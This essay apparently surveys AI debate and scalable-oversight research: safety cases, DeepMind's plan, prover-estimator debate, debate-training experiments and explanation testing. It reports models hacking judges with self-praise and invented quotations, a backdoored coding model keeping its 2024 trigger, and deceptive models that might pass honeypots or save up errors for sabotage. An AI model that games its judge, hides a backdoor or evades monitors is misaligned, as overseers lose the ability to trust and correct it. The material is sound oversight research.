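To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure in which someone writes out every possible argument and counterargument, and a judge decides every branch. They use this comparison because nobody can check the agent's answers against the truth; if they could, they would not need debate. The imaginary procedure is impractical, but it would presumably give correct answers on most of the questions the agent faces. The developer then needs a proof that debate along a single path gives nearly the same results. The claim also requires that the judges make no large systematic errors and that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer, a condition called stability. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for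 stability blank. They call for red-teaming of the developer's argument itself as evidence that they have not missed some other problem with the imaginary procedure.

The third claim depends on online training, in which the agent continues to be trained while the company uses it. Every action the agent takes is debated, on a question such as whether it is the right next action for the research. At regular intervals, the developer retrains the agent on the verdicts with the same reward as before, so that its incentive to be honest stays as strong as it was in training. The final research paper gets a more thorough check. The developer trains a version of the model as a checker, holds *n* debates about the paper, and uses the paper only if it is judged true in every debate.

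Continued training helps only if the agent cannot do much damage between updates. Buhl and colleagues express this as a bound. Let *ρ* be the most harm that one decision can do, *k* the number of steps before the developer retrains, *T* the total number of steps, and *ε*′ the fraction of errors that remains after debate training. Compared with a perfectly aligned agent, the total loss is at most on the order of

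*ρk*√*T* + *ρε*′*T*.

The first term grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its contribution to the average loss per step shrinks over time, while the second grows in proportion to the number of steps, so its contribution does not shrink. If debate leaves some errors in place, online training will not remove them, and the developer has to keep *ρ* small by other means. This is why the developer gives the data centre no outside connection and resets it after every run.

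The fourth claim then depends on how many errors the agent makes. Suppose it takes 2,000 actions in a run and gets 0.1% of them wrong, which makes two errors on average. If sabotaging a piece of research unnoticed would take 20 well-chosen errors, the setting looks safe. Buhl and colleagues conservatively assume that every error does as much harm as it could. But an average of two errors per run is also compatible with 20 errors in one run out of ten and none in the others. The developer would need some evidence that errors do not cluster, especially if the agent might be saving them up. Buhl and colleagues also note that separate runs might coordinate without exchanging messages, because they all use the same model.

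### Adding independent evidence to the debate argument

All this gives what Buhl and colleagues call an asymptotic guarantee, an argument that a model that performs well in training is approximately aligned. They suggest combining it with arguments from behavioural tests, experiments with model organisms, and an understanding of the model's internals. The behavioural tests could include honeypots, which are situations that offer the model an apparent chance to misbehave unnoticed. They think several independent arguments might add up to a decent safety case even if each has flaws.

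A lot depends on whether the arguments are independent. If three arguments each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8% if their flaws are unrelated, but 20% if they all fail under the same condition. For example, a model that can tell when it is being tested would pass the honeypots, and it might also do its best in debate training for as long as it believes somebody is watching. Evidence from the model's internals seems the most likely of the three to be independent, because it does not rely on the model choosing to reveal anything, but it is also the least developed.

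Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong alignment argument from their sketch. They say developers will need much better techniques before they can rely on arguments of this type. One missing piece was prover-estimator debate, the protocol they had in mind, which was unpublished when they wrote. Geoffrey Irving, one of the four authors, posted about it soon afterwards, in June 2025. The exploration guarantees, another missing piece, have proved harder to obtain.

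In 2026 Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that aims to find theoretical reasons to trust an AI system before anyone trains it. The founders say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, and they plan to pursue many in parallel. They also describe the problem with the first claim more bluntly than the sketch did, saying that debate is useless if safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them.

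Resolution hopes to fill this gap by combining debate with other theory. Learning theory, the study of how training shapes a network, could predict which equilibria debate training will reach and when a developer should intervene. Debate and similar methods would then be used to decide which behaviour to reward at those moments. Another line of work, heuristic arguments, tries to infer a model's knowledge from its mechanism. The founders want to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring training practice as close to those assumptions as possible. They do not expect to prove guarantees for real neural networks. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, says that nobody has a strong argument that the AI companies' own plans will work.

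### Google DeepMind's division of labour

Shah and colleagues assign different methods to different stages of a model's lifecycle. They propose debate mainly for training, as the leading example of what they call amplified oversight. Under amplified oversight, feedback on an answer should be as good as a person could give if they understood every reason the AI had for it and had unlimited time to reflect. In their example, a legal contract is several thousand pages long, and a second AI points a person to the few lines that defeat the client's purpose.

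Even with this help, a developer does not have the resources to debate everything a model does. AI judges that take fewer resources to run therefore handle most cases, in both training and deployment, and pass cases to more resource-intensive oversight when their confidence is low. This makes accurate uncertainty estimates very important, but Shah and colleagues describe language models as spotty at reporting their own uncertainty.

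The plan uses adversarial testing in two ways. During training, people or AI systems search for inputs on which the model behaves badly, a judge scores the model's behavior, and the developer trains the model on the results. After training, a red team carries out what Shah and colleagues call alignment stress tests. The team starts from the argument that the model is safe, picks a property the argument relies on, and looks for a counterexample under the worst conditions it can arrange. If it finds one, the developer should reconsider the safety argument.

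One of their examples is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and a larger team. It tested the assumption that if a model behaves badly on some set of inputs, standard reinforcement learning will train the behaviour away. The team trained coding models to insert security flaws whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, then gave them the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless. The models still inserted the flaws when the prompt said 2024. This is evidence against relying on ordinary training to remove a hidden behaviour, but it does not show how often such behaviours arise without somebody planting them.

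Interpretability has more uses than the other methods, and how good the tools must be depends on the use. A red team can use a fairly unreliable tool because the team tests every lead anyway. Shah and colleagues cite a finding by Ziegler and colleagues that highlighting the most influential words in a text cut the time people needed to find adversarial examples by 35%. Debaters could use interpretability to argue that their opponent is lying, as in Hubinger's proposal. The tools could then give a weak signal, but they would have to keep working against a model that is learning to beat them. To decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy, a developer needs tools that give high confidence, and Shah and colleagues think interpretability is currently very far from providing it.

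As a general rule, Shah and colleagues recommend using different techniques for training and for assurance, which means establishing after training that the model is safe. For example, a developer who plans to examine the model's activations after training might be wise not to show them to the judge during training, so that the examination remains a check that training hasn't used. Under this rule, Hubinger's debaters would use in training a check that DeepMind might prefer to save for assurance. But Shah and colleagues accept that monitoring after deployment can share techniques with assurance, and they want monitors to use every available source of information, including the model's internals.

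They call their plan a research agenda and say many of its problems remain open. They intend to focus their oversight research on debate because its theory lets them study some aspects before superhuman systems exist.

### What a designer still has to decide

The published proposals describe their components well, but the rules for combining them much less well.

| | Debate with transparency tools | Relaxed adversarial training | The debate safety case | DeepMind's plan |
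|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of steps | Debaters inspect each other during the debate | Inspection accompanies training throughout | Debate training, exploration guarantees, then deployment with further training | Oversight and adversarial training, stress tests, then monitoring |
| What happens when the evidence conflicts | The judge decides | The losses are added together, with no stated weights | One failed debate blocks a paper, but no rule covers other conflicts | The developer reconsiders the safety argument, with no fixed threshold |
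| What trains the model | The verdict, which may rest on internal evidence | Imitation and the overseer's estimate of catastrophe | Debate verdicts, before and after deployment | Verdicts of overseers and AI judges, with separate techniques for assurance |

Suppose the filter report's claim that failures fell to 1% survives every debate, but an interpretability tool detects something resembling deception in the agent's activations while it was writing the report. In Hubinger's debate, the opponent would raise this and the judge would have to weigh it, although the judge is the least capable participant and may not know how often the tool gives false alarms. With relaxed adversarial training, the alarm would raise one term of the loss, and whether it outweighed good imitation would depend on *λ*. The safety case has a strict rule for debates about the paper, but it does not specify whether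 an alarm from the internals should block a paper that passed all of them.

Shah and colleagues write that when an alarm is raised during deployment, the developer can audit the incident, replace the suspicious action with a safer one, or in extreme cases shut the system down. When a test before deployment contradicts the safety argument, the developer has to decide whether the argument still holds or needs more research. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a well-developed method for turning stress-test results into a number that settles whether to deploy.

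The order of steps can change what the evidence means. If the red team attacks the agent before debate training, the training then changes the model it tested, but if it attacks only afterwards, the developer learns of a weakness after paying for the whole training run. In the safety case, the agent also goes on training after deployment, so a test from last month may not apply to this month's version. Buhl and colleagues note that the agent may also become more capable, and so need fewer bad actions to sabotage the research. They do not specify how often the developer should repeat the pre-deployment tests.

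It can also be unclear which signals train the model. A developer may keep a check out of the loss but still discard every model that fails it. Hubinger reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah calls this a "mulligan", after the golf term for a free second attempt. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a deceptive model will pass. If a deceptive model has a 5% chance of passing the inspection, and the developer trains 20 models from scratch that all turn out deceptive, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a milder version of the problem, in which a developer chooses between versions of a model partly by how often each sets off the monitor, but they expect the effect to be minor in practice. That seems reasonable when the developer is choosing between a handful of versions, but less so when a company keeps retraining until a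 model passes.

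## Setting up the debate: players, rewards and judge

Before a developer can train the research agent by debate, somebody has to write the rules. The agent will debate many thousands of times, and training will reinforce whatever wins, so a loophole that hardly matters in one debate between people can shape the model.

### Choosing the rules

The developer can assign the sides or let the debaters choose them. In 2023, Anthropic had two debaters argue over questions with two possible answers, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used two-choice questions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, note that debaters in this earlier work had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement and makes it easy to measure how often the judge picks the right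 answer. But a debater that defends whichever side it gets does not learn which answer to give. If it chooses its own answer, the judge's verdict can train it to choose better ones.

In a symmetric debate, each side proposes an answer, such as Alaska or Bali for a holiday, and the judge picks the better one. This works for choosing a holiday, but two copies of the same model will often give the same answer to a maths problem, which leaves them little to argue about. A developer can instead use one answerer and one critic, and ask the judge whether the answer is right. The critic then needs to find only one flaw, which takes advantage of the fact that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. The reward in Kenton and colleagues' experiment pushes the critic to oppose every answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic can agree or disagree, so its agreement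 is also informative.

The shortest version has two turns, an answer and a critique. Adding a rebuttal lets the answerer expose a false accusation, but it also gives the answerer the last word. Both sides can instead speak at the same time in each round, so that neither sees the other's speech before finishing its own. The developer can also cap the length of each turn, which had a large effect on Kenton and colleagues' results.

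Under the simplest reward rule, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. The developer can also ask the judge several times and give each side its share of the votes. In both cases the two rewards add up to a constant, so the critic gains nothing by admitting that an answer is correct. To reward the critic for telling the truth, the developer would already have to know whether the answer is correct.

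The judge can stay fixed or keep learning while the debaters train. A fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses throughout training, which gives the debaters time to find them. Retraining the judge could fix those weaknesses, but the developer needs trustworthy verdicts to retrain it on. Kenton and colleagues froze their judge, and they contrast this with work by Lang and colleagues, who trained the weak supervisor on material generated by the strong debaters. That could make the judge better informed, but it also gives the debaters some influence over the judge's training.

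### What a judge can settle in theory

The 2018 PSPACE result comes from treating an argument as a game. If Alice claims that a large logical formula has a solution, she can write the solution down for the judge to check. Other claims are harder to support because whether her argument works depends on Bob's reply. Such a claim is true if Alice has an opening argument such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further argument, and so on to the end of the debate. Each extra exchange lets the judge settle a harder class of problems, so debates whose length grows with the size of the question can reach PSPACE.

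The judge reads only the moves the players actually make, and needs only polynomial time to decide who won. This is enough because a perfect Alice can always win if her claim is true, and a perfect Bob can always win if it is false. The result therefore requires perfect players with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake.

It also assumes that the players know what the judge will accept. In training they have to learn this from the verdicts, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* proves that a few wrong verdicts can then cause disproportionately many mistakes. For any fixed number *d*, there are problems where debaters who learn from a perfect judge need to make only *d* mistakes, but where *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. If *d* is 20, five wrong verdicts could cause something like 100 mistakes. In ordinary online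 learning, where the learner sees the answers afterwards, the number of mistakes grows roughly in step with the number of wrong labels. These are worst cases built for a proof, so real debate training may be much less sensitive to wrong verdicts.

The same work describes problems that debaters cannot learn as opponents but can learn, with a fixed number of mistakes, if they cooperate. This is perhaps not much use for oversight. A developer makes debaters compete because the debaters might not want to tell the truth, and relying on cooperation assumes that they do.

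Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in 2023, removes the need for unlimited computing power. An honest debater needs only a polynomial amount, and a dishonest one gains nothing from having exponentially more. In exchange, the method covers fewer problems, and the debaters have to write out the entire argument in a form that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that writes code. The AI would have to document how and why every piece of the program works, instead of defending only the parts that a reviewer questions.

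Even when the transcript is very long, the judge may need to read very little of it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge has to look up. In their method, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads which step Bob chose, the result that Alice gave for it, and the two inputs to that step. For a computation with *s* steps this takes

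log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

For a million steps that is about 23 bits, and for a trillion, about 43. The paper proves that the number of bits grows only logarithmically with the size of the question for essentially every problem that debate can settle. A human judgment can take much more work than reading a bit, since deciding whether one step of a legal argument holds can take an afternoon. The larger difficulty is that Bob has to find the wrong step among a million. He always can in this model, because both players have unlimited computing power.

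### A thousand steps and one error

Suppose that Alice, the research agent, supports a false conclusion about the filter with an argument of 1,000 steps. One step is wrong and the other 999 are right. The judge has time to check ten. If Bob knows which step is wrong, he names it and wins. But if he can do no better than guess, the ten steps he chooses will include the wrong one with probability

10 / 1,000 = 1%.

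Alice therefore wins 99 debates out of 100 with a false argument. The developer would have to run 69 debates about that argument to have a 50% chance of catching the error.

The judge learns almost nothing from the ten checks. If the argument were sound, the judge would always see ten correct steps, and with this one the judge sees them 99% of the time. A judge who initially thought the argument was equally likely to be flawed or sound would afterwards put the chance of a flaw at 49.7%. Rejecting all long arguments would stop Alice, but it would also stop honest agents whose work needs 1,000 steps.

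Breaking the argument into parts doesn't help Bob either. Suppose Alice divides the steps into ten blocks of 100, and Bob picks a block for her to divide into ten groups of ten. He then picks a group, and the judge checks all of it. Bob must guess correctly twice, each time with a one in ten chance, so he again succeeds 1% of the time.

Bob may even be certain that there is an error somewhere. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example, credited to Barnes, in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains an actual factor. Bob can run a fast test to confirm that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors. To show the judge which of Alice's claims is false, he would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Obfuscated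 arguments of this kind also arose unplanned in Barnes's 2020 experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

In ordinary recursive debate, Bob has to find the error. Prover-estimator debate asks him only to say how likely each part is to contain it. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice states a conclusion, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice divides her argument into parts, and Bob gives the probability that each part is correct.
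3. Alice chooses one part and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.
4. They divide that part in the same way, and continue until they reach a piece small enough for the judge to check.
5. Alice gains if Bob's probability was wrong in the direction she named, and loses if it was wrong in the other direction. The amount depends on how far off Bob was.

Alice can also gain along the way if Bob's probabilities for the parts contradict the probability he gave for the whole.

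In the example with 1,000 steps, suppose Bob is sure that there is one error but doesn't know where. He gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each block of 100 steps a 90% chance of being correct, which is consistent because exactly one of the ten blocks is wrong. Alice chooses a block and says that 90% is too low. She divides it into groups of ten steps, and Bob gives each group a 99% chance of being correct. Alice chooses a group and says that 99% is also too low, and the judge checks that group.

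If all ten steps are right, Alice gains 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If one is wrong, she loses 0.99. Since she doesn't know where the error is either, her average gain is

(0.99 × 0.01) − (0.01 × 0.99) = 0.

An argument that used to win 99 debates out of 100 now earns Alice nothing on average. She could gain only by knowing more than Bob about where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can, on average, give probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, without using too much more computing than she does. But his work grows very fast with the number of parts, *q*, into which Alice divides each claim. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), which is about a billion for ten parts but only 64 for two. Dividing the argument in half each time would therefore take Bob much less computing, although Alice would have to do it seven times instead of twice.

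This protection has a downside for honest provers. Suppose that all 1,000 steps are right and that Bob gives the same probabilities as before. Whichever group Alice chooses, the judge finds it correct and she earns 0.01. A dishonest Alice also earns 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100. Their rewards differ only in the remaining debate, when the judge happens to check the group with the error, so only that debate gives training a way to distinguish them.

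An honest prover does better if its argument meets the stability condition that the debate safety case also needs. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of changing. In a chain where every part must hold, *ρ* equals the number of parts. With ten parts, a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false, so *ρ* is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal is multiplied by roughly *ρ* each time Alice divides the argument, which gives about 10 × 10 = 100 here.

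Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose that 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works. To eliminate the majority, 100 of those 400 would have to be wrong, so each would need about a one in four chance of being wrong. This gives *ρ* = 4, as would 4,000 out of 6,000 studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical claims in Lean, where everything can depend on one step, and use prover-estimator debate for claims supported by many pieces of evidence.

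The honest prover must also be able to answer any question about the parts of its argument. If an argument is unstable, or its defender cannot answer questions about its parts, true claims may lose, but false claims still do not win on average. The proof does not show that the judge gets every individual question right. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found the error and corrected it in the July 2026 revision.

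Whether models can learn to play this game is a separate question. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe their work as the first test of the whole protocol with language models and reinforcement learning. They carefully match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, then study incentive misalignment in the game.

### Training a model by debate at Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues tested a simpler game in August 2026, with an answerer and a critic but no probabilities. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths problems and used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge. In the main debate runs, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

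The same model played both roles with different prompts. It first wrote a solution as the answerer, then read and critiqued that solution as the critic. Each role had a chain of thought hidden from the other role and the judge. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted on whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues collected eight votes and averaged them, so if six favoured the answerer, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Averaging reduces noise in the votes but doesn't correct the judge's consistent errors.

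They compared debate with training on the verdicts the same judge reaches without a critic, and with training on verified answers, which gives a rough upper limit.

| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Verified answers | 77.3% |

The gap between the judge alone (72.6%) and verified answers (77.3%) is 4.7 percentage points. Debate reached 74.7%, recovering 2.1 of those points, or about 45% of the gap.

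Two points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after accuracy peaked. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, but without one it fell as training continued, even as the reward kept rising. The developer could avoid this fall by stopping the first model's training at the peak, but would need the correct answers to know when that was.

To detect judge hacking, the researchers tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge who is always right and about 0 for a judge whose verdicts carry no information. If *TP* and *TN* are the numbers of right answers approved and wrong answers rejected, and *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of wrong answers approved and right answers rejected, it is

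(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

Suppose that 75 out of 100 solutions are right, and that the judge approves 72 of those but also 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its verdicts are correct 77% of the time, but the coefficient is only 0.26, because the judge approves almost everything. In the experiment the coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

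The falling coefficient reflected a change in the solutions. Without a critic, the answerer learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or an imaginary critic and praised its own work. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. In one case it gave the wrong answer to a problem about a pile of letters, added several rounds of this praise, and convinced the judge. The judge's written reasoning shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a real critic, the answerer still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not learn to insert such comments.

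The researchers prompted the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded, because conceding earned it no reward. It then behaved like a critic that they had told to argue against every solution. It pointed out steps that the answerer had skipped, but also complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem involved real or complex numbers.

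The reward could also override an instruction to give wrong answers. The answerer obeyed the instruction at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could read it. Training then brought its accuracy to about the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model with a goal it had learned for itself might be harder to change than one following a prompt.

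The comparison has some limitations. It pools four runs with a critic and three without, and there was only one run with verified answers. The researchers warn that their estimate of a 99.87% chance that debate has the higher peak is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also trained at a quarter of the learning rate, with only half of each batch improving the solutions. Slower training may therefore explain some of the delay in judge hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

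The judge also had to decide whether the final answer was right, which is harder than deciding whether an argument contains an error, because a flawed solution can still end in the right number. A judge who accepted the critic's objection might therefore have to solve the problem again, which would remove some of the advantage that debate has in theory.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The judge tended to accept longer critiques, so training rewarded length. When the critic nearly always wins, the answerer receives close to zero reward for right and wrong answers alike, so it learns little. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless something restricts the players.

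They tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on critiques and rebuttals, but not on solutions, and reduced the reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated the debate, but the answerer's accuracy held up.

A hundred words can be enough for a serious objection. In one debate, the answerer found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a certain value was possible. The critic replied that the equation has only one real root at that value, when the problem needed three, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. Pointing out the missing prompts in the filter report would take even fewer words. But a critic might need several pages to explain why a statistical correction was invalid, and a short version could sound no better than a bluff. The word limit therefore protects the judge from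 bad critiques but also rules out some good ones. Kenton and colleagues would like to find protocols, or use stronger judges, that allow longer critiques without losing this protection.

The critic's ability to find errors was probably not the main obstacle. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solutions fixed and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the frozen judge of the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. If so, part of the remaining gap to verified answers may come from limits on what this judge can be persuaded of, and a better critic would not close that part.

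### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its chain of thought and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the model hacked this judge faster. Adding a critic slowed the hacking, and adding a rebuttal after the critique slowed it further. Held-out accuracy was lowest without a critic, higher with one, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge with a critique alone. The normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal in preliminary tests, presumably because its verdicts were already reliable.

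Facing the weak judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the answerer of misreading the problem, and the answerer replied with capital letters and accusations of its own. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics when it read both sides, and the first solutions improved. A developer who wants only better solutions might accept this, but one who hoped that debate would train honest debaters should not, especially when the same model plays both roles.

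### Where the other experiments differ

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026. Accuracy rose again, but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had the last word, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first and attacked it only in its final turn.

Solutions can improve while verdicts get worse, because the answerer learns from the difference between the rewards for right and wrong solutions. If the judge approves 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, most right solutions are rejected, but they still receive four times as much reward on average as wrong ones. Debate can then work as a training signal even if its verdicts are too unreliable to filter finished answers.

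Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the contrast to task difficulty. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its maths problems, and the judge could already assess most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments, which left it something to improve. Their own problems were hard enough for the model to learn both to solve and to criticise without such a limit. They also used a more capable model, trained all of its parameters and kept its critiques short. With so many differences, nobody can say which one stopped the model from hacking the judge.

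Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute for training that takes less compute. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weaker model, acting as judge, score every pair. They imitated a better critic by favouring the critiques that most reduced the judge's confidence, and a better answerer by favouring the solutions that best survived criticism. On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest without any critique lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference. A rebuttal helped with programming and visual puzzles but hurt accuracy on formal proofs.

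*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model pairings. It helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. Rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. A developer could therefore test the critic and the judge on problems with known answers before paying for a training run, though a good result would not rule out judge hacking later.

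| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment | *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the debaters improved | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selection from many samples | They did not |
| Tasks | Hard competition maths | Easier competition maths | Programming, visual puzzles, formal proofs | Programming, visual puzzles |
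| Debaters' reasoning | Private chain of thought | Limited to 768 tokens | No private chain of thought | Varied with the model |
| Effect of a critic | Higher and more lasting accuracy | Higher accuracy, worse verdicts | Less judge hacking on two of three tasks | Better verdicts in three of five pairings |

The experiments disagree most directly about whether the critic has to be trained. Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than runs without one, and conclude that the critic must learn alongside the answerer. Gould and colleagues found an ordinary prompted critic sufficient on most questions. Both could be right, because Gould and colleagues chose among solutions from a model that never changed and so could not learn which errors the critic misses. A model trained for a long time against a frozen critic could learn this, just as it learns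 the weaknesses of a frozen judge. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect tricks that a model learns on one question and reuses on others, and that noise could hide small benefits from a better critic. A developer who wants to avoid training the critic would need to check that it still finds errors in the answerer's solutions after the answerer has been trained.

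## Adding explanations the judge can check

In the debate experiments, the judge read both sides and decided which was more convincing. A judge working this way can be swayed by things other than correctness, such as the length of a critique or an answerer's praise of its own work. An explanation could give the judge something to test. But people use "explanation" to mean at least four different things, and each needs a different test.

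### Four things called explanation

Suppose the judge asks the research agent to explain its claim that only 1% of the hostile prompts still produce a harmful reply. The agent might justify the figure by saying that it ran 1,000 prompts and ten produced harmful replies. It might instead report its own reason for writing 1%, which was that the log gave that figure. The developer could give the judge the agent's chain of thought, the text it wrote before answering. Or a researcher could examine the agent's activations and report that a pattern linked to deception was active.

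| Kind of explanation | What would show it false | Who can run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Justification of the answer | A wrong step, or a log that does not match | The judge or an opponent, with the log |
| The model's report of its own reasons | The agent still writes 1% when the log shows 5% | Anyone who can rerun the agent on changed inputs |
| Chain of thought | A factor that the text never mentions changes the answer | Someone who can see the text and rerun the agent, usually the developer |
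| Internal evidence | The pattern is just as active in honest reports, or removing it changes nothing | Someone with access to the model's weights |

A justification is the only kind of explanation here that a judge can check without running the agent. It can also be sound when the other kinds are false. If an agent justifies a reported failure rate of 1% by citing ten failures in 1,000 prompts, the calculation is correct regardless of why the agent reported it.

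*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that a chain of thought can leave out factors that biased the model's answer. The chain of thought therefore needs the same testing as any other report of the model's reasons.

### Predicting the model's behaviour, and changing the claimed cause

A tester can score an explanation by how much it helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* does. The test works best with some changes that should alter the answer if the explanation is right, and some that should not. If a predictor gets 28 out of 40 answers right without the explanation and 34 with it, the explanation has raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. An explanation like "I followed the evidence" would probably not raise accuracy, because it is compatible with almost any answer.

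Whoever wrote the explanation should not also test it, because they could choose changes that are sure to support it. In a debate, the opponent has a better incentive to look for changes that break it. But the opponent might cheat by altering several things at once and blaming the explanation for the result, so the judge should see exactly what changed.

Prediction can succeed without identifying the cause, so the tester also has to vary the supposed cause while keeping everything else the same. This is what Karvonen and colleagues did when they renamed the "max" and "min" parameters that had misled Gemma. It helps to vary a rival cause as well. Suppose the agent says that it wrote 1% because of the log, but the tester suspects that the company's request for a large improvement also mattered. The tester runs the agent 20 times in each of four situations and counts how often it reports 1%:

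| | Log shows 1% | Log shows 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Request for a large improvement | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The agent's explanation passes perfectly when the request is neutral. The bottom row shows that the explanation is incomplete, because a different request can make the agent report 1% when the log shows 5%. A tester who didn't think to change the request would have missed this.

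Researchers can run the same kind of test on a model's internals by suppressing an activation pattern and seeing whether the answer changes. They also need to disturb an unrelated pattern by a similar amount for comparison, since any large disturbance might change the answer.

### Scoring descriptions of neurons

Before researchers can suppress the right pattern, they need to know what the model's components respond to. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, has 2.3 million neurons, far too many for people to describe by hand. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce trained a model, called an explainer, to write the descriptions. The method scores each description by how well it predicts when the neuron fires:

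1. The explainer proposes several descriptions of a neuron, such as "fires on percentages".
2. A second model, the simulator, reads one description and predicts how strongly the neuron will fire at each point in a text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the neuron's actual firing and scores the description.
4. The researchers train the explainer on the descriptions with the highest scores.

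The explainer started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and outperformed GPT-4, which is probably at least ten times larger.

The score depends on what the neuron does, so a description doesn't score higher just for sounding good to a reader. But the explainer can still exploit the simulator by wording descriptions to suit it better than they suit people. Transluce compared its descriptions with ones written by people, and in spot checks the higher-scoring descriptions seemed better. A further safeguard would be to score some descriptions with a simulator that wasn't used in training.

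Even with a perfect description of a neuron, the judge knows only when it fires. A neuron that fires on percentages will be active while the agent writes "1%", whether or not it influenced the choice of figure. To find out, someone has to suppress the neuron and run the agent again.

### Prover-verifier games

A developer can also train a model to write justifications that are easier to check. Anil and colleagues proposed prover-verifier games for this in 2021. In the version that Kirchner and colleagues used in 2024, a helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that a weaker verifier accepts, and a sneaky prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and then the provers train against the improved verifier. As the verifier becomes stricter, the helpful prover has to write solutions that are more clearly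 correct.

Kirchner and colleagues found that the training also made solutions easier for people to check in limited time. This matters because the provers had learned to satisfy a model, and solutions written that way may still be hard for people to follow. But training the verifier requires knowing which solutions are correct, so the method works most directly on problems like school maths. A developer who wants to use it on research reports would have to hope that training on such problems also makes the reports easier to check.

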